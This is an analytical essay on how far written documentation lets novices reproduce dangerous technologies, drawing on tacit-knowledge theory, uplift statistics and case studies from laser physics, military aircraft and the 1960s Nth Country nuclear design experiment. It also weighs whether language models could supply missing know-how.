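# How much written technical information helps inexperienced groups do dangerous technical work

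## What instructions carry and what they leave out

Researchers who study weapons proliferation (the spread of weapons to states or groups that did not have them before) have long asked who could use a complete public description of a dangerous technology. Papers, manuals and drawings cost almost nothing to copy, yet the people who copy them often cannot make the thing described. The United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of its wartime atomic bomb project, in 1945. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, recounts how the question has returned in biology with each new technique since the 1980s, because commentators expected each one to remove the need for expertise. The latest candidates for removing that need are language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions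 and carry on a dialogue. They matter most for novices, people with little or no practical experience of a task, whatever their general education.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal on intelligence, Dennis argues that a lack of hands-on experience probably won't stop a nuclear weapons programme, but the programme will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He is writing about states, which can pay for years of trial and error; a small group in hiding may not outlast the same delay. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees a greater obstacle for biological weapons. She argues that when part of the original know-how is missing, reproducing someone else's result or device becomes very difficult or impossible, even for experts. How far the two disagree depends on what kind of know-how is missing and whether a reader could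 get it in some other way.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words, symbols, drawings or files and pass on without personal contact. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has written down, or that nobody can write down, and that people usually gain by practice or by working with someone who has it. This form of the distinction owes much to MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 work on nuclear weapons design. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter because a better manual can supply what an expert has merely not written down, but no manual can supply what nobody can write down.

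Cycling is the usual example of what instructions leave out. A reader can learn from a manual what the parts of a bicycle are called and how the brakes and gears work, but not how to balance. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that he could say he knew how to ride a bicycle, but that this did not mean he could tell how he kept his balance. Shapin writes in *An Example of the Good Life* that nobody can write instructions that would let a non-cyclist read them, get on and ride off.

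Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who had emigrated to Britain, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he started from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". He had come to it partly through politics. According to Fehér's *Science and Liberalism*, a 1935 trip to the Soviet Union made a strong impression on him. At the end of the decade he entered a public dispute with J. D. Bernal, a Marxist whose book *The Social Function of Science* (1939) called for the state to plan research. Polanyi and others formed the Society for Freedom in Science in Britain in 1940 to oppose such planning.

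Polanyi argued that if research depends on tacit knowledge that only practising researchers possess, a ministry lacks that knowledge and cannot sensibly direct the work. In *The Republic of Science* (1962) he added an argument about coordination. He compared scientists to helpers putting together a jigsaw puzzle, each watching what the others have just fitted. Placing them under a single authority, he wrote, would reduce their joint effectiveness to that of the one person at the centre.

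All this helps explain why Polanyi stressed what outsiders cannot obtain and took less interest in how much they could obtain with some effort, but it doesn't make the observation about bicycles false. The sociologist Harry Collins complains that Polanyi "made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling 2010, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). Judging how much a weapons manual would help its readers requires a less mysterious account of tacit knowledge, one that separates the know-how they could pick up easily from the rest.

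### Three kinds of unwritten knowledge

Collins came to the subject in the early 1970s by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* he divides tacit knowledge, which Polanyi had treated as one thing, into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Gorman (2002), in *Types of Knowledge and Their Roles in Technology Transfer*, instead distinguishes information, skills, judgement and wisdom. Collins's scheme suits questions about copying better because it sorts knowledge by why it isn't written down.

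Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could describe but has not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls it knowledge "that is tacit for no deep reason". Often the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear, which he calls "mismatched saliences". A cook who has used the same oven for twenty years may leave out of a recipe that the oven runs hot because she no longer thinks about it, though she could explain this if a reader asked.

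Collins adds that people can make this kind of knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time". The process is gradual because the expert usually learns which omission mattered only after somebody has failed because of it. The list of omissions is also open-ended, since water, equipment, reagents and staff differ from one laboratory to the next. One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main objections to treating published protocols as if they were skills is that users have to adapt them to the place where they work, and the original author could not have foreseen every adaptation.

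Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body and the senses. Collins thinks science could in principle explain it, since bodies and brains are physical. An explanation of balance might help an engineer build a machine that stays upright, but it would not teach anyone to cycle. People learn such skills through practice, although for some tasks a machine can perform the movements instead.

Collective tacit knowledge is the most disputed of the three. Collins says it depends on taking part in a society, and he sees no way to make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". He gives the example of a master baker. Engineers can mechanise much of the baker's work, but it takes the people who bake and eat bread to judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins confuses "collective" with "social"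 by inferring a collective fact from evidence that concerns only people interacting. If Turner is right, the knowledge is held by individuals who have spent time with one another, and an outsider could acquire it through enough of the same contact.

Writers on biological weapons use a similar division with different names. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge. It cites Revill and Jefferson's 2014 work on tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime for these categories. The two schemes correspond as follows.

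| What the reader lacks | Collins's term | Term in biosecurity | Harmless example | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something that an expert could write down but has not | Relational | Weak | An undocumented adjustment to a laboratory protocol | A fuller text, or an answer to a question |
| Skill of the hands and senses | Somatic | Somatic | Using a pipette smoothly | Practice, or in some cases a machine |
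| Knowledge that depends on a group | Collective | Communal (a partial match) | Judging whether a loaf is acceptable; running a project that needs several specialities | Time spent in the group, or the building of a team |

The last row is only an approximate match. Collins is writing about knowledge that belongs to a whole society or profession, and a single competent baker has the relevant judgement. In the biosecurity literature, communal knowledge belongs to a working team, and no one member has all of it.

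Even within biosecurity, "communal knowledge" has two meanings. Sandbrink describes it as knowledge that emerges when several areas of expertise come together, and he expects that an AI assistant able to draw on many disciplines might lower this barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes it as knowledge that a team creates during a project, that exceeds the sum of what its members know, and that tends to disappear when they separate. Large projects probably need both kinds. A widely read adviser, human or artificial, could plausibly stand in for a missing specialist, but could not supply what a team has learned about its own equipment and mistakes, because that knowledge did not exist before the team did the work.

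Short statements about AI are similarly ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that general-purpose AI systems can provide "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'", meaning practical expertise that people usually build up only in the laboratory. This is easy to accept for relational tacit knowledge, because a model trained on many protocols and discussion forums may well contain a tip that one protocol omits. It is much harder to see how a written answer could give a novice steady hands. On collective tacit knowledge, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Collins and Thorne's 2026 argument that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed in conversation within small expert groups, and that language models cannot currently access this knowledge. As early as 2014, Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had eroded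 some aspects of tacit knowledge.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns against defining tacit knowledge as a stock of laboratory tips, since a machine that supplied enough tips would then remove the barrier. The warning is fair, but it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that whatever an expert supplied could not have been written down. Collins notes that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them. In each case, the reader is stuck until someone with the knowledge helps. So when a group fails with good documents and succeeds after an expert visits, it is unclear from the visit alone whether the expert supplied one forgotten sentence or months of training. The length of the visit and what the group could do by itself afterwards give some indication.

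### Obstacles other than skill

A reader with every necessary skill may still fail for other reasons. Dennis begins his article with a partial list of what a nuclear weapons programme requires, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a place to test, and institutions capable of managing a very large construction project. Problems with secrecy, materials, money or organisation are especially easy to mistake for missing know-how.

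Collins counts a deliberately kept secret as relational tacit knowledge, because an outsider has to obtain it from someone who knows it. For weapons, it is better to distinguish secrets from tacit knowledge. A secret dimension on a drawing is explicit knowledge, so a spy can obtain it by photographing the drawing, but the photograph won't include tips the draughtsman never wrote down. Classification and computer security therefore protect secrets but do little to control know-how that travels with people.

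An experienced bomb designer without fissile material cannot build a bomb, however good the instructions are. Money has a less direct effect. It pays for equipment and wages, but also for failed attempts, which are one way groups acquire tacit knowledge. A rich programme can therefore make up for a poor manual, while a better manual that prevents two failures out of five may help a poor group more than its authors would guess.

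Organisation is the hardest to separate from skill. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, treat it as an obstacle beyond tacit knowledge, because each stage of a biological weapons programme, from research to production and testing, needs its own structure and division of labour, and people from different teams have to cooperate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley instead counts an organisation's working culture as another store of tacit knowledge. A workable distinction is that communal knowledge is what a team has learned, while organisation covers who may talk to whom, who decides, and whether people stay long enough to learn anything. Covert programmes tend to be poorly organised in this sense, because the measures that prevent detection also keep colleagues apart.

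These obstacles make the historical record hard to interpret. Failed programmes usually lacked several things at once, so evidence that a programme lacked skill does not show that this decided the outcome. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, concludes that developing a militarily useful biological weapon is not "merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". That is good evidence that skill was necessary in addition to the rest, but it does not show how much of the difficulty came from a lack of skill, which one would need to know to say how much a better text would help.

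### Uplift as a comparison

The standard word for such help is uplift, which means how much better a person or group does with a given source of help than the same people, or similar ones, do without it. Some writers use the term more loosely. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines "capability uplift" as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. That definition describes what the AI system can do, but a very capable system may still add little to what its user could have found in a textbook.

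How much a chatbot seems to help can depend on what it is compared with. The same chatbot may look impressive compared with no help and ordinary compared with a search engine. Sandbrink mentions an exercise in which students without scientific training used language models for an hour and obtained information relevant to pandemic misuse. He notes that no second group tried to find the same information on the internet, so nobody can tell how much the models added. The most reliable way to find out is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the help, so that they can attribute a difference in results to it.

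Researchers can express the same result in several ways. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone and 20% complete it when they also have an AI model. The gain is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, or 20 ÷ 10 = 2. ("Risk" is a term from medicine and here means the chance of success.) The odds ratio divides the odds with the model by the odds without it, where odds are successes divided by failures. The odds are 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 with the model and 10 ÷ 90, or about 0.111, without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

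In general, if p₀ is the success rate without help and p₁ the rate with it:

- gain = p₁ − p₀
- risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] = risk ratio × (1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)

The last expression shows why the odds ratio exceeds the risk ratio whenever help raises the success rate. The failure rate without help, 1 − p₀, is then higher than the failure rate with help. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare but differ greatly when it is common. The following invented cases all have a risk ratio of 2.

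| Success without help | Success with help | Gain in percentage points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 80% | 40 | 2 | 6 |

"Twice as likely to succeed" can describe a rise in novices' success rate from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. To interpret a published multiple, readers need to know the starting rate and whether the multiple is a risk ratio or an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study in which novices with a language model were "4.16 times more accurate" on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. If the internet-only group had answered 10% of the questions correctly, a risk ratio of 4.16 would put the language-model group at about 42%, while an odds ratio of 4.16 would put it at about 32%. A risk ratio of 4.16 would be impossible if the internet-only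 group had answered 25% correctly, because the other group would have needed to answer more than 100% correctly.

When a task is so hard that nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the risk ratio can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero, so researchers can report only the gain in percentage points. This can easily happen in small trials of difficult laboratory work. Researchers may then count the intermediate steps that each person completed, which gives usable numbers but doesn't show how often those steps would lead to a finished result.

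## Replication in civilian laboratories and engineering

Before anyone ran trials of AI help, researchers judged how much a document leaves out by studying replication, which is other groups' attempts to reproduce a published result. They recorded what each group had read, whom it had met and whether it succeeded. If competent groups fail with the documents alone but succeed after meeting people who have done the work, the documents probably lacked something the groups needed.

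This reasoning can go wrong. A group may fail for reasons other than a lack of skill, such as secrecy, a shortage of materials or money, or giving up too soon. Success after a visit is also ambiguous, because groups choose whether to visit. Suppose that ten strong laboratories and ten weak ones try to copy a device, that each strong one has a 60% chance of success and each weak one 10%, and that visits make no difference. If eight of the strong laboratories and two of the weak ones arrange a visit, about five of the ten visitors will succeed, compared with about two of the ten others, so visits will appear to make success 2.5 times as likely.

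### The TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), the study that made the method well known, traced how British laboratories learned to build the "transversely excited atmospheric" laser, a gas laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Earlier gas lasers had not worked above about half that pressure, because the electric current tended to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem by sending very short pulses across the laser instead of along it. Origin had a working device early in 1968 but did not announce it until 1970, because the work was classified.

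The laser suited the method well. It cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would already own. Someone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. It was easy to tell whether an attempt had succeeded, because the laser either worked or didn't.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found two government and five university laboratories in Britain that had built the laser or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others, then checked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and journals. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

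Most of the British scientists had first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. The first journal article followed in June, and by the time Collins wrote, about thirteen new papers a quarter were citing that article. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, but nobody had built one that worked, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports as written sources.

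The laboratories that learned to build the laser did so from a laboratory that already had one working, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Collins mapped twelve main transfers of information, four of which involved someone moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. A single visit was often not enough, and groups that still failed after visiting went back or telephoned. Respondents also described two failed attempts to learn from a person who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

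Some of what the visitors picked up was quite simple. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins describes a large, heavy capacitor that had to sit close to the top electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold it there. Circuit diagrams don't show distances, so people who had only the diagram, which was correct, naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the connecting lead was then too long for the laser to work.

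The electrodes caused a different problem. One source laboratory supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make them. The precision was unnecessary, since another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape with templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that talking to the others could have saved the laboratory that could not make the electrodes perhaps six months and £2,000.

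Both facts can be stated in a sentence, so they count as relational in Collins's later scheme. Other knowledge was missing because nobody had it yet. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the more advanced version worked. A British group that entered the field late built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why the copy failed, and gave up.

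Withheld facts explain these failures much better than a lack of money or ordinary equipment does. General incompetence is also a poor explanation, since the people involved were professional physicists. A scientist at Origin told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Many laboratories saw each other as competitors. Some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one scientist said he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The early articles' authors had not tried to write usable instructions, so the failure of those articles shows less about the limits of writing than it first seems to.

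A better test was under way when Collins was writing. An American university laboratory had set out to follow a newer article that gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. Its first step was to telephone the authors to ask whether the published tolerances were right, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would end. His evidence also has a gap, because few groups will keep struggling with a text alone when they can telephone its authors. Collins allows that a laboratory might have reinvented the laser by working out for itself what the first group had learned. He notes that a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version.

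Selection is a problem here as well. Six of the twelve transfers grew out of earlier exchanges of information, and most of the others depended on direct or indirect acquaintance. Nearly every laboratory preferred to help those who could offer something in return. Better-connected and more capable groups therefore probably got more help, as in the invented example above. Collins also warns that his study may exaggerate how much physicists in general depend on contact, because he chose a new, experimental field in which little of the necessary skill would have been part of anyone's training.

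### Measurements on sapphire

A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), followed one group before and after contact, which removes part of the selection problem. It describes attempts to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q expresses how slowly a vibration in a material dies away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for gravitational-wave detectors because they would add less noise to the signal.

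Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting quality factors (Q) of up to 400 million for sapphire for about twenty years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to match them, but until 1999 nobody outside Moscow got much above 50 million. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures. Others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals developed for military use, and the Russians did nothing to clear this up. A false high reading was unlikely because nearly every mistake in this experiment lets energy escape, which lowers the measured Q.

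In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty different ways of suspending it without getting a reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them. An outside observer could easily have attributed the low readings to a lack of skill.

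Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. The group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week and then measured a Q of more than 100 million, the first such result in the West. They measured a similar value in sapphire grown in America. One of them later repeated the measurement on American sapphire at Stanford, with no Russian present.

The Glasgow physicists said they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value once several runs agreed, whereas Checkhov kept making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it. He also halved the time they spent pumping air out of the chamber, since most trial runs did not need the best vacuum, and he hung the crystal on a much shorter thread. He used fine silk where they had used steel piano wire, and he greased it by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Not everyone's skin worked,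 so the Glasgow physicists began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on the thread. One experimenter could tell by looking whether there was enough grease, but could not describe the right amount.

Braginsky and two colleagues had already published some of this in a book, which said that a fatty film mattered where the thread touched the crystal and included a diagram with a very short suspension. A reader could easily take the short thread for a feature of the drawing rather than of the experiment. This is the mismatch of saliences mentioned earlier. Publishing more detail may not solve it, because more detail can also make it harder to see which details matter.

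The success with American crystals rules out Russian sapphire as the explanation. But Checkhov brought silk thread as well as skill, and the group had another year to practise. Working beside him also convinced them that the Russian results were real, so they persisted through months of failure when they might otherwise have stopped. It is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from technique and how much from confidence.

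In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. If that report is right, personal contact saved time but was not essential.

Building on the point about confidence, Collins proposes that experimenters publish how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now. His example is a measurement that first took about 165 runs over 17 months and now takes about seven for each new sample. A reader who has failed thirty times would then know that this is normal. Such a note would not convey the feel of a greased thread, but it would take only a few lines and might keep a group from giving up too early.

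### The cyclotron

The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that E. O. Lawrence invented at Berkeley, also illustrates the method, though the evidence is much thinner. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, and he described it in his Nobel lecture. Dennis writes that other laboratories nevertheless often could not build a cyclotron without one of Lawrence's students. When Merle Tuve, among the best experimental nuclear physicists of the 1930s, decided to build one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure the project succeeded.

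Tuve's decision is good evidence that an expert thought an experienced builder was worth paying for. It doesn't show that he would have failed alone, since a sensible director would hire such a person just to avoid a year's delay. Dennis goes further, stating that only people who had already built a cyclotron could build one elsewhere, but he doesn't say which laboratories tried without such people or what else those laboratories lacked. A laboratory that could attract one of Lawrence's students probably also had more money and better workshops than one that couldn't.

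Glasgow needed a few weeks with Checkhov, while a graduate who joins the staff can stay until the machine works, and has usually spent years learning on the original. This suggests that the missing know-how amounts to more than a few forgotten sentences, although a new employee may also stay because there is plenty of work to do. The need for such people did not last, since, as Dennis points out, companies can now buy a sophisticated accelerator for industrial use.

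### Military aircraft and jet engines

In the laboratory cases, one person could carry most of the missing knowledge, which is not true of large engineering projects. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy over the past century, despite espionage and global trade, because they have become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A part that works by itself may still interfere with the parts around it, and engineers discover many of these conflicts only by building and testing.

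They compare Germany's attempt to match the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, with China's attempt to match the American F-22, a stealth fighter (one that is hard to detect by radar) that entered service in 2005. By their account, China had nearly every advantage over Germany, but it was copying a more complex weapon.

| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
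|---|---|---|
| Growth of the copier's economy | 88% (1890–1916) | 3,092% (1991–2017) |
| Growth of its military spending | Doubled | Rose about tenfold |
| Access to foreign designs and know-how | Limited, and partly unused | Very extensive |
| Result | Matched the original in three to five years | Still behind after about twenty years, as of 2019 |

Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers obtained about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also acquired the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. But its own fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 with older engines because the planned ones were not ready. China spent about $22 billion on developing an engine for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. One engine exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later, according to an anonymous source, engineers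 still had not found the main cause of the engine's problems.

Personal contact helped less when China copied the Su-27, an older Russian fighter, than it had in Glasgow. Russia licensed China to produce the aircraft, and Russian experts trained Chinese workers to assemble it and make key materials. China broke the agreement in 2004 to build its own version. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian aircraft. The training evidently did not teach the workers everything they needed to make a good engine.

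Gilli and Gilli explain this by how knowledge is spread across many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, a later American fighter. A defector from a project of that size could offer only a small part of its knowledge. Even outstanding individuals have large gaps in what they know. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, one of the most admired aircraft designers of the century, believed that the F-117 would never fly because its shape was so inefficient. He was right about the shape, but software that adjusted the controls many times a second made the plane flyable. Dozens of people had spent more than twenty years developing that kind of flight control.

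In an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli says that stolen designs may also be out of date, leave out production methods, or contain instructions that make no sense to people who missed the discussions behind them. He says it is "much better" to have the designs than not, but that the copier must still learn to make the parts and fit them together.

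It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from tacit knowledge. Gilli and Gilli emphasize what they call absorptive capacity, meaning everything a country needs before it can use foreign knowledge. This includes skilled people and past experience, but also laboratories, wind tunnels and machine tools. One of their examples concerns tools more than know-how. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

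The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and a study that its air force commissioned in 2017 put the cost of restarting production at $10 billion, even though the country would be working from its own documents. A restart also needs tooling and suppliers, so the figure is at best an upper limit on the cost of the lost know-how.

The cost comparison between the two fighters is even weaker. Gilli and Gilli quote $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, and put China's saving at 14 to 20%, although the saving at those prices would be 16 to 30%. An aircraft's price also depends on wages, production numbers and performance, so it is a poor measure of how much China saved in development by copying.

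In a reply to the article, The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Farley proposes two other causes. Export controls stop firms and friendly governments from selling advanced technology to China, and intellectual property law may keep countries like China from parts of the industrial base they would need. He adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the legitimate arms trade, through which states willingly share technology. Gilli and Gilli responded in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth has spread remarkably slowly, even though its scientific principles date from the nineteenth century. That is true, but effective export controls would also slow its spread. Two cases a century apart can't separate the explanations, because the legal restrictions, the machines and the required skills all differed between them.

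Political scientists also objected that a state with enough political will would find a way. Gady reports that Mauro Gilli replied that some production skills take a long time to master however much a government wants them, and that copying has become far harder but not impossible. Later events fit that answer fairly well. According to Trud's *Китай направи пробив*, a Bulgarian newspaper report that relies on *Military Watch Magazine*, the first series-built J-20 with the intended Chinese engine, the WS-15, flew on 27 December 2025. A late obstacle had been making turbine blades and discs of consistent quality in large numbers. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ*, published in 2026, also reports series production and says the engine has more thrust than the F-22's.

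Neither report is official confirmation, and thrust figures don't show how long an engine lasts between overhauls. If the reports are broadly right, China's apparent failure to copy the engine by 2019 was a delay, which it could wait out because it had money, a large industry and no need to hide the programme. The result also depends on when someone looks. A researcher who counted successes in 2019 would have recorded the engine as a failure, just as one who left Glasgow in early 1999 would have concluded that the visits had not worked.

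## Nuclear weapons: from a design on paper to a working device

In the 1960s a few young physicists with no weapons experience designed an atomic bomb from published sources in about three person-years. The Soviet Union and Britain both had detailed descriptions of a working bomb, but they needed four or five years and thousands of people before they could test their own. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the physicists only produced a design, while the two states had to build a device. But people who focus on the physicists tend to think that a lack of skill offers little protection, while those who focus on the states tend to think it offers a lot.

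### The Nth Country Experiment

In the late 1950s American intelligence analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to acquire nuclear weapons. After France tested a bomb in early 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country" instead, since any number might follow. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, started a secret project to learn how hard it would be for such a country to design a bomb. The Nuclear Museum quotes the laboratory as asking whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified technology alone.

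The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that obtained declassified reports on the project, describes how it worked. Livermore first recruited David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. The team had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that even a small number of such weapons would affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could use open literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical support, but not classified information.

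Livermore had planned for the project to take one year. The team finished its draft report in December 1966 and held a "hypothetical test" of the design in April 1967. The choice of design accounted for some of that time. The team picked the more difficult of the two types of bomb that the United States had used in 1945, partly because it was the more "appealing problem". Two reviewers remarked that this was logical for scientists, but that the leaders of an Nth country might care more about quick results.

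Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies and laboratories, explaining their design to officials, before anyone told them whether it would work. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who had edited the project's report, gave them the verdict. Dobson told journalists decades later that Frank had said the device "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. A State Department notice from the time also described the design as workable, but the Energy Department has withheld the report's conclusions about feasibility, so outsiders can't check how the laboratory reached its judgement.

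### Help that the designers received

The laboratory tried hard to keep its know-how from the team. The recruits could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because Frank and his colleagues feared that an expert might give something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Few replication studies have taken such a sensible precaution against leaking tacit knowledge. It wasn't perfect, since the team's own report had a section on possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the published literature.

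The team still received expert help, even though it had to ask in writing. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when the physicists wanted to test an idea, they wrote a description of the test and gave it to an intermediary. The intermediary passed it to bomb designers whose names the physicists did not know, and the designers calculated the result and sent it back.

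A real Nth country would have had nobody to send such a letter to. It would have had to build the equipment for each test, train people to use it, and decide whether a disappointing result came from a bad idea or a badly run test. The team could rely on the answers it received, much as the Glasgow physicists could rely on Checkhov's assurance that a high reading was possible. The experiment therefore measured what capable people can do with published literature and a reliable source of test results. It probably overstates what they could have done with the literature alone, though nobody can say by how much without knowing how many test results the designers calculated and how much those results changed the design.

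The recruits were also novices only in a narrow sense. When someone at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore selected its physicists strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and he ranked the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They had shown that they could do independent research, which includes recognizing when a calculation has probably gone wrong.

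The team also knew that a bomb could work, as every later programme has. Dobson thought this was their main advantage over the wartime physicists. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. Groves testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb went off.

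The team did not produce nuclear material, make the parts or assemble a device, though Nautilus mentions a few controlled explosions during the project. The design apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from, but no shop tried to build it. In its report, the team assumed that the Nth country had the factories and workshops. A typical estimate for the material plants alone was $60 million, and running them would have cost about $10 million a year, including wages for several hundred people.

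Nautilus concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon, and that scientific know-how was not the limiting factor. The claim about design is reasonable if the country also has physicists this good and some way to test their ideas. The claim about know-how goes too far, because the experiment stopped before most of the practical know-how would have mattered. Frank told his audiences that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

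### What the weapons designers said they knew

MacKenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, make the best-known case that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argue that a programme must either learn from people who have this knowledge or work much of it out again, so the spread of the bomb looks more like repeated reinvention than copying. A later version of the article is a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

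The Manhattan Project designed its bombs at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Many of the physicists expected the design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be simple to make once the nuclear material was available. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

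The physicists evidently could not tell from their theory how much work a bomb would take. But some of the knowledge they lacked was explicit, not tacit. In 1944, for example, the laboratory had to abandon one of its planned designs after an unexpected measurement, and anyone could later write down the result. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the rest might also have been explicit knowledge, from metallurgy and engineering rather than physics. They read the history as evidence against this, but they call the conclusion tentative because historians of the project were not asking this question.

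Their other evidence about design comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s these laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines for predicting how a weapon would behave, but designers insisted they still needed judgement, meaning a feel for which results to trust and which small changes matter. Estimates of the number of experienced designers in the country at the time ranged from about fifty to seventy. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

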